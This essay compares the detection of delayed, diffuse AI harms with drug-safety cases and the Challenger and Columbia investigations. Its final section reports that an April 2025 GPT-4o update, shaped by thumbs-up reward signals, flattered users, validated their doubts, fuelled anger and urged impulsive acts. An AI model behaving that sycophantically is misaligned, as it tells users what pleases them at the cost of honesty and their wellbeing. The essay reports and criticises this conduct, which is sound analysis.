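# Detecting and attributing delayed, diffuse harms from AI, compared with the Challenger and Columbia failures

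## Visible failures and harms that appear late

The United States lost two Space Shuttles in flight. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986, on live television, and Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth in 2003. Each accident killed all seven people on board. Everyone watching soon knew that something had gone wrong, when, and who had died, but investigators still had to work out why.

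Some harm from AI follows the same pattern. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, it was clear which machine had hit her. Chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people use, could do harm that is much harder to see. As an invented example, if 500 million people used chatbots and this caused one extra case of serious depression per 100,000 users each year, there would be 5,000 extra cases a year, about 700 times the number of people killed in either shuttle accident. Yet a family doctor with 2,000 patients, all of them users, would see on average one such case every fifty years, among many depressions with other causes.

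Three possible harms of this sort are often raised: persuasion, help to attackers and damage to mental health. A voter might ask a chatbot about a tax proposal over several weeks and drift toward the view its answers favour. A criminal with little skill might get a chatbot to write code that locks a hospital out of its own records four months later. A lonely student might talk to a chatbot every night, stop seeing friends and become depressed. The chatbot's part in these examples is clear only because they are made up, and real cases come without that information.

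### Four properties

People tend to describe such harms with words like "subtle" or "long-term", which conflate four properties that each make an investigation difficult in a different way.

- Delay: time passes between exposure to a cause and the appearance of the harm. Epidemiologists call this time the latency.
- Spread: the harm falls thinly on many people, so that no single case reveals its total size. This is diffuse harm.
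- Many contributing causes: several things act together to produce one case.
- No distinctive outcome: the same thing also happens to people who never met the suspected cause.

Any of these features can occur without the others. Diethylstilbestrol (DES), a drug that doctors once prescribed in pregnancy, is an example of delay on its own. The James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect* recounts that a young woman developed a rare tumour of the vagina, and her mother suggested that the DES she had taken while pregnant two decades earlier might have caused it. The link was noticed despite the delay because the illness was so unusual in someone that age.

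A vaccine that gives millions of people a sore arm the same evening causes diffuse harm, but the harm is immediate and easy to attribute because the pain is at the injection site. In *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Venning (1982) re-examined 52 first reports of suspected drug reactions from the medical journals of 1963 and put local reactions of this kind among those whose cause was beyond doubt. The Challenger disaster had many contributing causes, including a faulty seal, a cold morning and a decision to launch, but it lacked the other three properties, since the loss was immediate, confined to one vehicle and unmistakable.

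Short-sightedness is a very common complaint, but a single patient on the antibiotic tetracycline convinced Venning that the drug could cause it, because the patient's short-sightedness came back when they took the drug again. Doctors call this test rechallenge. It works for effects that appear fairly soon and then go away, but not for a heart attack.

The opposite extreme is an illness that only one cause produces, which lawyers and epidemiologists call a signature disease. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter written for American judges, gives two examples, the lung disease asbestosis and the vaginal cancer of young women whose mothers took DES. *Signature Diseases in the New Reference Manual* (Schachtman Law, 2026) objects to both, though not equally. Asbestosis has one cause by definition, but in many patients a doctor cannot tell it from other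 scarring of the lungs. The cancer was known before anyone gave DES to pregnant women, and it still occurs without the drug. The objection seems right, and it suggests treating distinctiveness as a matter of degree that depends on how rare the outcome is when the suspected cause is absent.

### Detection and attribution

Detection means noticing that a harm is occurring, or occurring more often than before. Attribution means showing that a particular cause produced the harm, or how much of it that cause produced. The losses of Challenger and Columbia were obvious, so investigators only had to attribute them. A diffuse harm can go undetected, and even if it is detected, investigators can fail to attribute it.

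Suppose newspapers report ten suicides in one year among users of a chatbot. To get a rate, one has to divide this count by the exposure denominator, which is the amount of use behind it and may be measured in people, hours, miles or flights. Ten deaths among 50,000 users is a rate of 20 per 100,000. Among 50 million users, the rate is 0.02 per 100,000, which is far below the suicide rate of any sizeable country and shows mainly that newspapers hear of very few cases. The rate then has to be compared with the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs without the suspected cause.

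Researchers use the base rate to estimate the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the suspected cause. They cannot observe the counterfactual for an individual, who either used the chatbot or did not. They therefore compare people who were exposed with similar people who were not, and most disputes about such studies are about whether the two groups were similar enough.

Attribution also involves both general causation, which is whether a cause can produce a type of harm, and specific causation, which is whether it did so in a particular case. *Differential Etiology*, by Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, discusses American lawsuits over toxic substances, in which the injured person must prove both. Green and colleagues cite the finding of the British researchers Doll and Hill that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate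 of non-smokers. That finding helped establish that smoking causes lung cancer, but not why any one smoker fell ill, a question that Green and colleagues say epidemiology cannot answer.

These difficulties mostly do not arise with sudden injuries. Green and colleagues note that a court may need no scientific evidence of causation when the mechanism is well understood or the harm closely follows the cause. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025), from the newer edition of the same manual, makes a similar distinction, in which toxic substances that cause disease, rather than traumatic injuries, often raise the difficult questions. No one needs a comparison group to know that a shuttle crew would have lived if the vehicle had held together.

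### Thalidomide and rofecoxib

Drug safety has dealt with this problem for longer than most fields, and two of its disasters sit near opposite ends of it.

Thalidomide was a German sedative of the late 1950s that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, reports that it was sold in 46 countries and that more than 10,000 children were born with malformations. The best known of these was phocomelia, in which the long bones of a limb are short or missing, so that a hand may grow almost directly from the shoulder. Phocomelia is normally very rare. Pakkasjärvi, Syvänen and colleagues (2022), in *Amelia and phocomelia in Finland*, found seven cases in 949,098 births, or 0.74 per 100,000, and they quote a worldwide figure of 0.62. At the worldwide rate, an obstetrician who delivers 200 babies a year would see one case about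 every 800 years on average.

A handful of cases was enough to raise the alarm about thalidomide. In December 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride reported in a three-paragraph letter to *The Lancet*, reproduced in UNSW Embryology's *William McBride* (2016), that he had seen multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20% of the babies whose mothers had taken the drug. The Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz had been working on the same problem, and his reply to McBride, *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities* (1962), reported 52 malformed infants whose mothers had taken it in early pregnancy. Comparisons between countries indicated what would have happened without the drug. According to Sydney University Press, West Germany had thousands of such babies and East Germany none, while Canada had more than 150 and the United States, where regulators had not approved the drug, almost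 none.

Besides the anecdotal evidence, Lenz identified the period of pregnancy with the greatest risk and compared the number of defects with the number expected, as the James Lind Library describes. The short, regular latency also helped. Vargesson puts the dangerous window at days 20 to 36 after fertilisation, and the damage was plainly visible at birth some months later.

Even with these advantages, detection was slow. Jick (2008), in *Learning how to control biases in studies to identify adverse effects*, cites an estimate that 9,000 affected babies were born before doctors recognised the effect. Vargesson also mentions reports of more miscarriages in the same years. These were probably another harm, but no one will ever count them, because miscarriage is common and the extra cases looked like any others.

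Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller used mainly for arthritis. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) report in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* that over 80 million people used it between May 1999 and September 2004. The drug raised the rate of heart attacks. In the British records they examined, users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure were 74 on average, and a doctor whose 74-year-old patient has a heart attack does not usually suspect the arthritis tablets. According to Jick, doctors may recognise a drug's effect without formal studies if it often causes an illness that is otherwise very rare, such as phocomelia. But if the drug occasionally causes a common illness, such as a heart attack in old age, even a randomised trial can miss the effect unless the trial is very large.

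One of the 1963 reports that Venning followed up described a heart attack in a woman on the contraceptive pill. It took seven years for a study to verify the link and thirteen for doctors in general to accept it.

An early hint that rofecoxib might harm the heart came from a trial called VIGOR. *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction* reports 18 non-fatal heart attacks among 4,047 patients on rofecoxib, and 4 among 4,029 on naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no untreated group, so it couldn't show whether rofecoxib harmed the heart or naproxen protected it. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, by Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, describes a later trial, APPROVe, which tested whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel and gave half of its patients a placebo. Over about two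 and a half years, 19 of the 1,287 patients on rofecoxib had a non-fatal heart attack, compared with 6 of the 1,299 on placebo. *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* counts every kind of harmful clot and gives 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004.

The relative risk is the rate among exposed people divided by the rate among comparable unexposed people. Here it is about three for non-fatal heart attacks and a little under two for all clots, which is good evidence of general causation. If the placebo group shows what would have happened without the drug, about six of the 19 patients would have had their heart attack anyway, but no one can tell from the hospital files which six.

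The total damage is still uncertain. Moslemzadeh and colleagues extrapolate from the trial's 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients to a potential 1.3 million extra cardiovascular events worldwide. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives about 100,000 unnecessary heart attacks in the United States. The worldwide figure is probably too high because it assumes that all 80 million users had the same risk as trial patients who took the drug for years. Moslemzadeh and colleagues found a raised risk only in people who had taken it continuously for more than three months.

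Their main result is more encouraging. Using British medical records, they found that an alert analyst could have seen the problem within two years of the launch. The records would not have settled the size of the harm, however, because the estimates depended on the method. When they compared patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with other rofecoxib users, current use was associated with an 18% higher risk. When they compared each patient's last three months with earlier periods for the same patient, the figure was 83%, though growing sales of a drug can inflate this kind of estimate.

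### Which drug the AI harms resemble

Mental-health effects mostly resemble the harms from rofecoxib. Depression, self-harm and psychosis were common before chatbots existed, and each case usually has several causes. Jick also notes that people take medicines because something is already wrong with them, and someone who talks to a chatbot all night may likewise be doing so because they are unwell. One group of cases is more like thalidomide. A psychiatrist who meets several patients convinced that a chatbot has chosen them for a mission is in something like McBride's position, and may also have the transcripts. But the content of a delusion shows only that the chatbot played a part in the illness, not that the patient would have stayed well without it or would not have built the delusion around something else.

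Harm from persuasion is harder to detect than harm from rofecoxib. A heart attack brings the patient to a hospital, where staff record it, but a voter who has changed their mind about a tax doesn't report it to anyone and may feel, perhaps correctly, that they have learned something. There is no register of changed opinions from which to take a base rate, only surveys, and people disagree about which changes count as harm. However, persuasion is easier to study by experiment than either drug. Researchers may not knowingly expose people to a suspected poison, as Green and colleagues point out, but they can randomly assign volunteers to talk politics with a chatbot and then ask what they think.

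AI's help to attackers does not closely resemble either drug case. An attack that locks a hospital out of its records is easy to detect. It is harder to detect the uplift, which is the extra ability the attacker gained from AI beyond what other tools and sources already gave. In everyday fraud and computer break-ins, AI adds an unknown number of cases to an already large total, as rofecoxib did. An attack with an engineered virus would be rare enough for one case to alarm the world, as with thalidomide, but its rarity would be evidence of an attacker, not of a chatbot's help. Attackers also hide their methods, whereas Lenz could ask the mothers what they had taken, and they had no reason to lie to him.

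The table compares the three harms with a launch failure. The entries for AI are expectations based on the nature of each harm, not measured values.

| | Delay | Spread | Contributing causes | Distinctive outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch failure | Seconds or minutes | A few people in one vehicle | Several, which investigators can trace | Yes |
| Persuasion | Minutes for an opinion, months for a vote | Thin, over very many users | Many: news, friends, campaigns | No |
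| Help to attackers | Days to years | Few attackers; one victim or very many | The attacker's skill, other tools, weak defences | Often for the attack, rarely for AI's part in it |
| Mental-health effects | Days to months, perhaps longer | Severe for some, possibly mild for many | Many: earlier illness, isolation, life events | Seldom; delusions about a chatbot come closest |

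## What the Challenger and Columbia investigations found

A Space Shuttle at launch had three main parts: a winged orbiter that carried the crew, a large external tank of liquid fuel, and two solid-fuel boosters. Challenger broke up because a joint in one of its boosters leaked, and Columbia broke up because a piece of the tank's insulation hit its wing. Both problems had existed for years before the accidents, and many people at NASA, the American space agency, knew about them.

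### How investigators traced the causes

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), or Rogers Commission, concluded that Challenger's right booster leaked at the joint between its two lower segments. Two rubber loops called O-rings sealed each such joint to keep the hot gas in. Launch cameras had filmed dark smoke coming from the joint in the first second and a flame there about 59 seconds into the flight. Soon afterwards, telemetry (measurements radioed to the ground) showed pressure in the right booster dropping below that in the left. The flame reached the external tank, and the vehicle broke up at 73 seconds. Salvage crews later recovered pieces of the booster from the Atlantic that had a hole burned through them at the joint.

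Columbia's failure took longer than Challenger's. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a piece of insulating foam came off the external tank 81.7 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003. It struck the front edge of the left wing and broke one of the heat-resistant reinforced carbon-carbon panels that protected it. The crew then worked in orbit with a hole in the wing. During re-entry on 1 February, superheated air entered through the hole and melted the aluminium structure behind it, and the orbiter broke up 16 minutes before its scheduled landing. The latency was therefore 16 days, during which nobody noticed any effect of the damage.

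More than 25,000 people searched for debris, and they found a recorder whose sensor readings from the left wing showed heat spreading inward from the front edge. The readings and the melted wreckage pointed to the area the foam had hit, but some engineers still doubted that anything so light could break a panel. In July 2003 a team working for the Board fired a block of foam weighing less than two pounds at a real wing panel at over 500 miles an hour, knocking out a hole about 16 inches across. The test established general causation, that foam could break a panel, and the wreckage and recordings established specific causation, that it had done so on Columbia. Researchers studying rofecoxib established only general causation.

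### The flights missing from the O-ring comparison

Engineers had worried about the booster joint since before the first shuttle flight. In a 1977 test at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, the joint opened slightly under pressure, although the design relied on it closing. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that year that leaving the design unchanged would be unacceptable. He repeated the objection in two memos that his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979.

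Hot gas was not supposed to touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one O-ring, and nobody mentioned this at the top-level review before the next launch. As the damage recurred, Thiokol and NASA set limits for it. They calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, so they accepted any erosion within the calculated limit. In April 1985, a ring in a different joint, at the booster's nozzle, eroded by 0.171 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which in principle barred further flights until someone resolved the problem or justified flying with it, but he waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

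Few people saw all the evidence about the booster joints. In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest so far, and Thiokol noted in its 18-page analysis of the damage that cold made leaks more likely. For the final review at NASA headquarters, officials cut the analysis to a single page that did not mention temperature. That July a Thiokol engineer, Roger Boisjoly, warned the company's vice president for engineering that the joint could cause a catastrophe and loss of life. His colleague Robert Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should stop shipping boosters until it fixed the joint. He told the Rogers Commission that he had said so, but not to the right people.

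On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was 31°F, just below freezing and 22 degrees colder than any earlier launch. Engineers and managers at Thiokol, Marshall and Kennedy Space Center discussed the forecast in a three-hour conference call. Seven earlier flights, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, had come back with damaged O-rings in the joints between booster segments. The coldest and warmest of these flights had more damaged rings than the five in between, so a chart of the seven looks like a shallow U and shows no sign that cold matters.

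The comparison left out the flights without damage. *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger* (Simonoff, 1999), a set of statistics teaching notes, lists all 23 earlier flights whose boosters could be examined.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53°F to 63°F | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F to 81°F | 3 | 16 |

All four cold flights had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. (The Rogers Commission counted 20 warmer flights, probably because it included one whose boosters sank.) If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cutoff between cold and warm was chosen after looking at the data, but the pattern is hard to dismiss.

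The undamaged flights belong in the total used to calculate the damage rate, and leaving them out hid the link between temperature and damage completely. Databases of AI incidents have a similar gap, because they list failures but not the uses that went well. Cherry's *Challenger*, a handout for statistics students, suggests that people might have seen the trend even in the incomplete chart if the 75°F flight had had one damaged ring instead of two.

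Accounts differ on which charts the participants saw. The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley published a reanalysis of the O-ring data in 1989. Its introduction, which Cherry reprints, describes the chart of seven flights as important to the discussion that night. Simonoff writes that two Thiokol employees made the damage-only table after the accident to illustrate the reasoning, and that the charts Thiokol faxed to NASA were even less informative. Either way, nobody on the call had a plot of all the flights.

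Simonoff analyzed the full data with logistic regression, a standard method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to a measurement such as temperature. Each extra degree Fahrenheit was associated with a fall of about 11% in the odds that a given O-ring would be damaged, and the model gave each ring about an 82% chance of damage at 31°F. When he left out an unusual flight at 75°F, the odds fell by 16% per degree and the chance of damage at 31°F rose to 96%. Both estimates for 31°F are extrapolations far below any temperature at which a shuttle had flown, and they concern damage, which earlier flights had survived.

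Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley also estimated that the probability of a catastrophic failure of these joints was at least 13% at 31°F, and would have been about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. This difference was a strong reason to wait. But if the probability at 31°F was 13%, about seven in eight launches at that temperature would have survived, and each one would have made it easier to argue that cold was harmless.

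Thiokol's engineers at first advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers then reversed the advice and told NASA that the temperature data were not conclusive. The Rogers Commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice, the engineers' continuing opposition, or the recent O-ring problems. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

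### How foam became a maintenance issue

The external tank held liquid hydrogen and oxygen at hundreds of degrees below zero. Without its layer of foam, ice would have formed on the outside and fallen onto the orbiter at launch. The original design rules prohibited debris from coming off the critical part of the tank. The orbiter's heat shield only had to withstand impacts of up to 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip falling off a table. Some parts of it were soft enough to mark with a thumbnail.

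Foam still came off during launches, starting with the first flight in 1981, when debris damaged Columbia so badly that technicians replaced more than 300 heat-shield tiles. Engineers later said they would have struggled to approve that launch if they had known about the debris in advance. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable pictures, and inferred it on the rest from dents in the tiles. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 dents, 31 of them more than an inch across.

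The largest pieces came from the bipod, a two-legged strut that joined the tank to the nose of the orbiter. Technicians covered the foot of each leg with a foam ramp that they shaped by hand. The first known loss from a bipod ramp came in June 1983, when a 19-inch piece fell off during a Challenger flight. NASA recorded it as an in-flight anomaly, which meant that before the next launch someone had to solve the problem or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. Managers closed the case after technicians repaired the orbiter's tiles, though nobody had fixed the cause of the foam loss.

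Over the next two decades NASA described foam damage in milder terms. In 1990 it began to call the damage a "turnaround" issue, meaning one that affected the time needed to prepare an orbiter for its next flight. In 1992 a piece of foam 26 inches long caused the largest area of tile damage in shuttle history. One NASA office classed the problem as an accepted risk, which is still a danger, while another decided that it was not a safety issue at all. By 1993 managers were closing cases because they considered such damage "in-family", or within past experience.

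Atlantis had a near miss in December 1988, when debris knocked off a tile and exposed the shuttle's metal skin to the heat of re-entry. The missing tile happened to sit over a thick aluminium plate, and the mission's commander, Robert Gibson, later told the Board that without the plate the heat might have burned through. But this debris came from the nose of a booster, and NASA considered the matter closed once it had switched to a better coating there.

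In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a piece of bipod foam about a foot long hit one of Atlantis's boosters. Photo analysts recommended that NASA record it as an in-flight anomaly, as it had done with every earlier bipod loss it knew of. Managers instead asked the tank's engineers for an explanation, and let the deadline for it slip until after Columbia's mission.

At the review before the next launch, Jerry Smelser, the manager of the tank project, argued that the tank was safe to fly because foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights. He also said, incorrectly, that the design of the ramp had not changed. NASA's safety office put the chance that a ramp would shed foam again at about 1%, while the Board later put it at about 10%. The safety office had counted only the 61 flights since the last foam loss it knew of. With two ramps per flight, that made one loss among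 122 ramps, or about 1%. This calculation treated the left and right ramps as equally likely to shed foam, although only the left ever had.

### Which losses the cameras caught

After the accident, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board had NASA search all its old pictures for foam lost from the bipod ramps. NASA found seven losses, including the one on Columbia's last flight, all from the left ramp. It had previously missed two of them, on Columbia flights in 1992 and 1994, even though it had the pictures.

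Only 72 of the 113 missions had pictures good enough to show whether the left ramp was intact. The pictures showed losses on seven of those missions, or about 10%. If the other 41 missions had the same rate, about four more losses went unseen.

Five of the seven foam losses happened on Columbia, but that count may partly reflect Columbia's more complete record. Before the Challenger accident, only Challenger and Columbia carried a camera that photographed the tank after it separated. The Board had at first suspected that the number of losses on Columbia was a clue NASA should have followed up.

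| Orbiter | Flights | Flights with images of the bipod | Known left-ramp losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | 28 | 26 | 5 |
| Challenger | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Atlantis | 26 | 14 | 1 |
| Discovery | 30 | 14 | 0 |
| Endeavour | 19 | 12 | 0 |

(The third column adds up to 73, one more than the Board's own total.)

Across all flights, the foam loss rate was 18% for Columbia and 2% for the other four orbiters together, a ratio of almost eight. Among flights with images, the rates were 19% (5 in 26) and 4% (2 in 47), a ratio of about four and a half. Differences in camera coverage therefore explain part of the gap, but a large gap remains.

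The rest of the difference could be luck. If the seven losses had fallen at random on the flights with images, Columbia would have had five or more of them about one time in 20. Columbia was singled out only after the counts were known, and the chance that some orbiter would stand out that much is higher. NASA also used a new tank for every flight, so there is no obvious reason for tanks to shed more foam when they flew with Columbia. The Board concluded that the coincidence was probably due to the cameras. Its figures support only the weaker conclusion that the cameras exaggerated the difference and that seven events are too few to show whether any of it was real.

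### Columbia's last flight

Photo analysts noticed the foam strike the day after launch. Five camera sites had tracked the shuttle as it climbed, but two did not capture the strike, one lost track of the vehicle, one had a badly maintained, out-of-focus lens, and one showed only the top of the wing. The analysts knew that something large had hit the left wing, but could not see exactly where or what it had done. In the first of three such requests, their chairman, Bob Page, asked a shuttle manager, Wayne Hale, to ask the military for pictures of Columbia in orbit.

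Engineers from NASA and its contractors meanwhile formed a Debris Assessment Team. To estimate the damage they used Crater, a formula for the depth *p* to which debris digs into a heat-shield tile:

$$p = \frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\,d\,\rho_P^{0.27}\,(V-V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}$$

*L*, *d* and *ρ<sub>P</sub>* are the length, diameter and density of the debris. *V* is the part of its speed directed straight into the tile, and *V\** is the speed it needs to break the tile's coating. *S<sub>T</sub>* and *ρ<sub>T</sub>* are the strength and density of the tile. Engineers had checked the Crater formula against tests with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The piece that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches, about 400 times the volume of the largest test piece, and nobody knew how accurate Crater was at that size.

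Crater nevertheless predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick. The team discounted this because the formula had overestimated damage in the tests with small pieces and did not account for a tougher layer at the bottom of each tile. For the panels on the wing's front edge, the team used a similar formula that engineers had calibrated with ice. It predicted that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees, and one of the team's scenarios had the foam hitting a panel at 21 degrees. The team reasoned that foam would not get through because it is less dense than ice. Both adjustments were plausible, but no one had tested either with a piece anywhere near this size.

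The Debris Assessment Team agreed that it needed pictures. On 21 January a contractor's manager, Bob White, passed on its request by phone, and the team's co-chair, Rodney Rocha, emailed his own engineering manager to ask whether NASA could "beg" for outside help. The next morning Hale and a colleague got the military to start planning to take them. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team running the flight, then asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures. None of them knew of one, and she did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it.

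A manager told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need". When the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later asked team members what that meant, most shrugged. The team wanted the pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but had to show that it was bad before NASA would seek them.

This reversed the usual burden of proof. NASA's rule for in-flight anomalies required the people who wanted to fly to show that a problem was harmless, but with Columbia the engineers had to show that it was dangerous. Something similar happened on the call before Challenger's launch, where Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley say the key question was what would have counted as proof that launching was unsafe. If engineers have to prove that a flight is unsafe, missing data makes it more likely to go ahead.

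The Board also counted eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. Rocha had emailed another manager to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing, but got no reply. Nobody asked the astronaut David Brown for the rest of his film of the tank falling away, which might have shown the missing foam. NASA's highest-ranking safety official heard about a possible request for pictures and left the matter to the shuttle managers. On 29 January William Readdy, NASA's associate administrator for space flight, told a colleague that NASA would accept the military's offer of pictures only if taking them did not interfere with other work, and none were taken.

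On 24 January the team presented its results to Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support for the flight. Its analysis did not show a danger to the crew, but the engineers stressed that they did not know where the foam had struck and that they had used Crater far outside its tested range. An hour later McCormack summarised this from memory for Ham's team. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but when Ham asked whether it was only a turnaround issue, he said that it was. The official minutes left out the foam altogether, so the engineers' doubts had been reduced at each step up, as had happened with the O-rings.

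According to notes the Board obtained, Ham had also said there was nothing they could do even if they found damage. Nobody had checked whether that was true. The Board later worked out a rescue and repair plan that might have brought the crew home.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger decision, called this kind of drift the normalization of deviance. A group comes to accept a departure from its own safety rules because nothing bad has followed so far, without anyone having to decide to be reckless. Gas was not supposed to touch the O-rings. When they burned a little and the shuttle still came home, engineers worked out how much burning a ring could stand. The next burned ring was within that limit, so it no longer counted as a departure. For foam, the limit was whatever earlier flights had survived.

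Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, compared relying on past successful flights to playing Russian roulette, in which each harmless pull of the trigger makes the next one seem safer. Past success is evidence of safety, but it is often weaker evidence than it seems. If foam had a 1 in 100 chance of destroying the orbiter on every flight, there would still be about a one in three chance of completing 112 flights without such a loss. Most of those flights also provide little evidence about large pieces of foam. Foam was known to have broken off the bipod ramp six times before Columbia's last flight. If each of those losses had carried a 1 in 7 chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 40% chance that none of the six caused one.

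Some people noticed that the argument was weak. On the sixth day of Columbia's flight, Ham looked up the rationale for continuing to fly after the October foam loss and wrote to her boss that it "was lousy then and still is". The Board thought she was worried about the next launch, which NASA might have had to delay if the rationale didn't hold up. NASA was trying to meet a February 2004 deadline for a section of the International Space Station, and headquarters had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date.

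### Hindsight

Readers of these records know how the flights ended, so they tend to overestimate how easy the failures were to foresee, which psychologists call hindsight bias. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Rogers Commission considered the loss of Challenger a predictable accident. But an investigator who starts from a burned joint will find the memos about that joint, and has little reason to read the equally serious warnings about parts that did not fail. The same applies to anyone who reads an AI company's internal warnings after a harm becomes public.

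Parts of the Columbia record support this objection. By the time Ham's team first discussed the foam at a meeting, it had already dealt with excess weight, a leaking water separator, a jammed camera and other issues. Rocha, who pressed hard for pictures, wrote on 26 January that the completed analysis showed no danger to the crew.

Outside experts had studied the heat shield too. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a specialist in risk analysis, recalls in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* that she chose to study the tiles after the Challenger accident because astronauts and the head of NASA's mission-safety office were worried about them. In 1990 she and Paul Fishback estimated that tile failure would destroy an orbiter on about one flight in 1,000. They attributed about 40% of that risk to debris, which works out at about one flight in 2,500. Their estimate, made before the Columbia accident,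 was for the tiles, whereas the foam that destroyed Columbia broke a nearby panel on the wing's edge.

The objection has less force against what people wrote or asked for at the time. Boisjoly described the failure of the joint six months before it happened. NASA had the 16 undamaged flights in its own records and could have plotted them without knowing what would happen. In 1988, when a camera showed debris hitting Atlantis, Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage the day after launch. Inspecting it was the obvious thing to do even without knowing how the flight would end, and Columbia's engineers were asking for much the same. Columbia's managers could have known that nobody had looked at the wing, even though they could not have known it had a hole in it. Taking the pictures would have interrupted the crew's experiments for a while.

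## Warnings AI companies saw before harm became public

OpenAI has had to explain at least twice why it did not act on a warning. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, even though some testers had said that something felt wrong. Two months later it banned a user who had been describing gun violence, but it did not tell the police. In February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

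Much less is public about these decisions than about NASA's. The shuttle investigators could read internal memos and question the people who wrote them. The evidence here comes mostly from OpenAI's own statements, from journalists who talked to its employees, and from people who are suing it.

### The update that flattered users

GPT-4o was the default AI model behind ChatGPT in early 2025, and OpenAI updated it every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during an update, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

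People often approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, combined with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. The updated model complimented users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, behaviour that AI researchers call sycophancy.

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding. Safety tests, which could block a release, mostly concerned harm a malicious user might do, though OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and recorded whether they liked it and how much they used it. Experienced staff also did what OpenAI calls a vibe check, talking to the model to judge how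 it felt to use.

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in *The New York Times*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many versions of the update and that one, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. But the Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off, prolonged conversations too much and praised people extravagantly. Three employees recalled that the team had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss the sycophancy.

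OpenAI's account is milder. It acknowledges that some testers found the behaviour slightly off, but says that they did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Both versions could be true if the team's discussion never became part of the formal test results. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so overruling people who had identified it would be harder to defend than overruling people who had only a vague feeling that something was wrong.

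The release process included no test for sycophancy, so the testers had no measurement of it to weigh against the good results. OpenAI chose to launch because the users who had tried the update liked it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but neither account names who made the final decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

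In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for relying too much on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. In a longer account on 2 May, it mentioned them and called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even if the metrics looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgement.

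Going back to the previous version, GG, solved less than it seemed to. GG dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI released a less flattering default model, GPT-5, in August.

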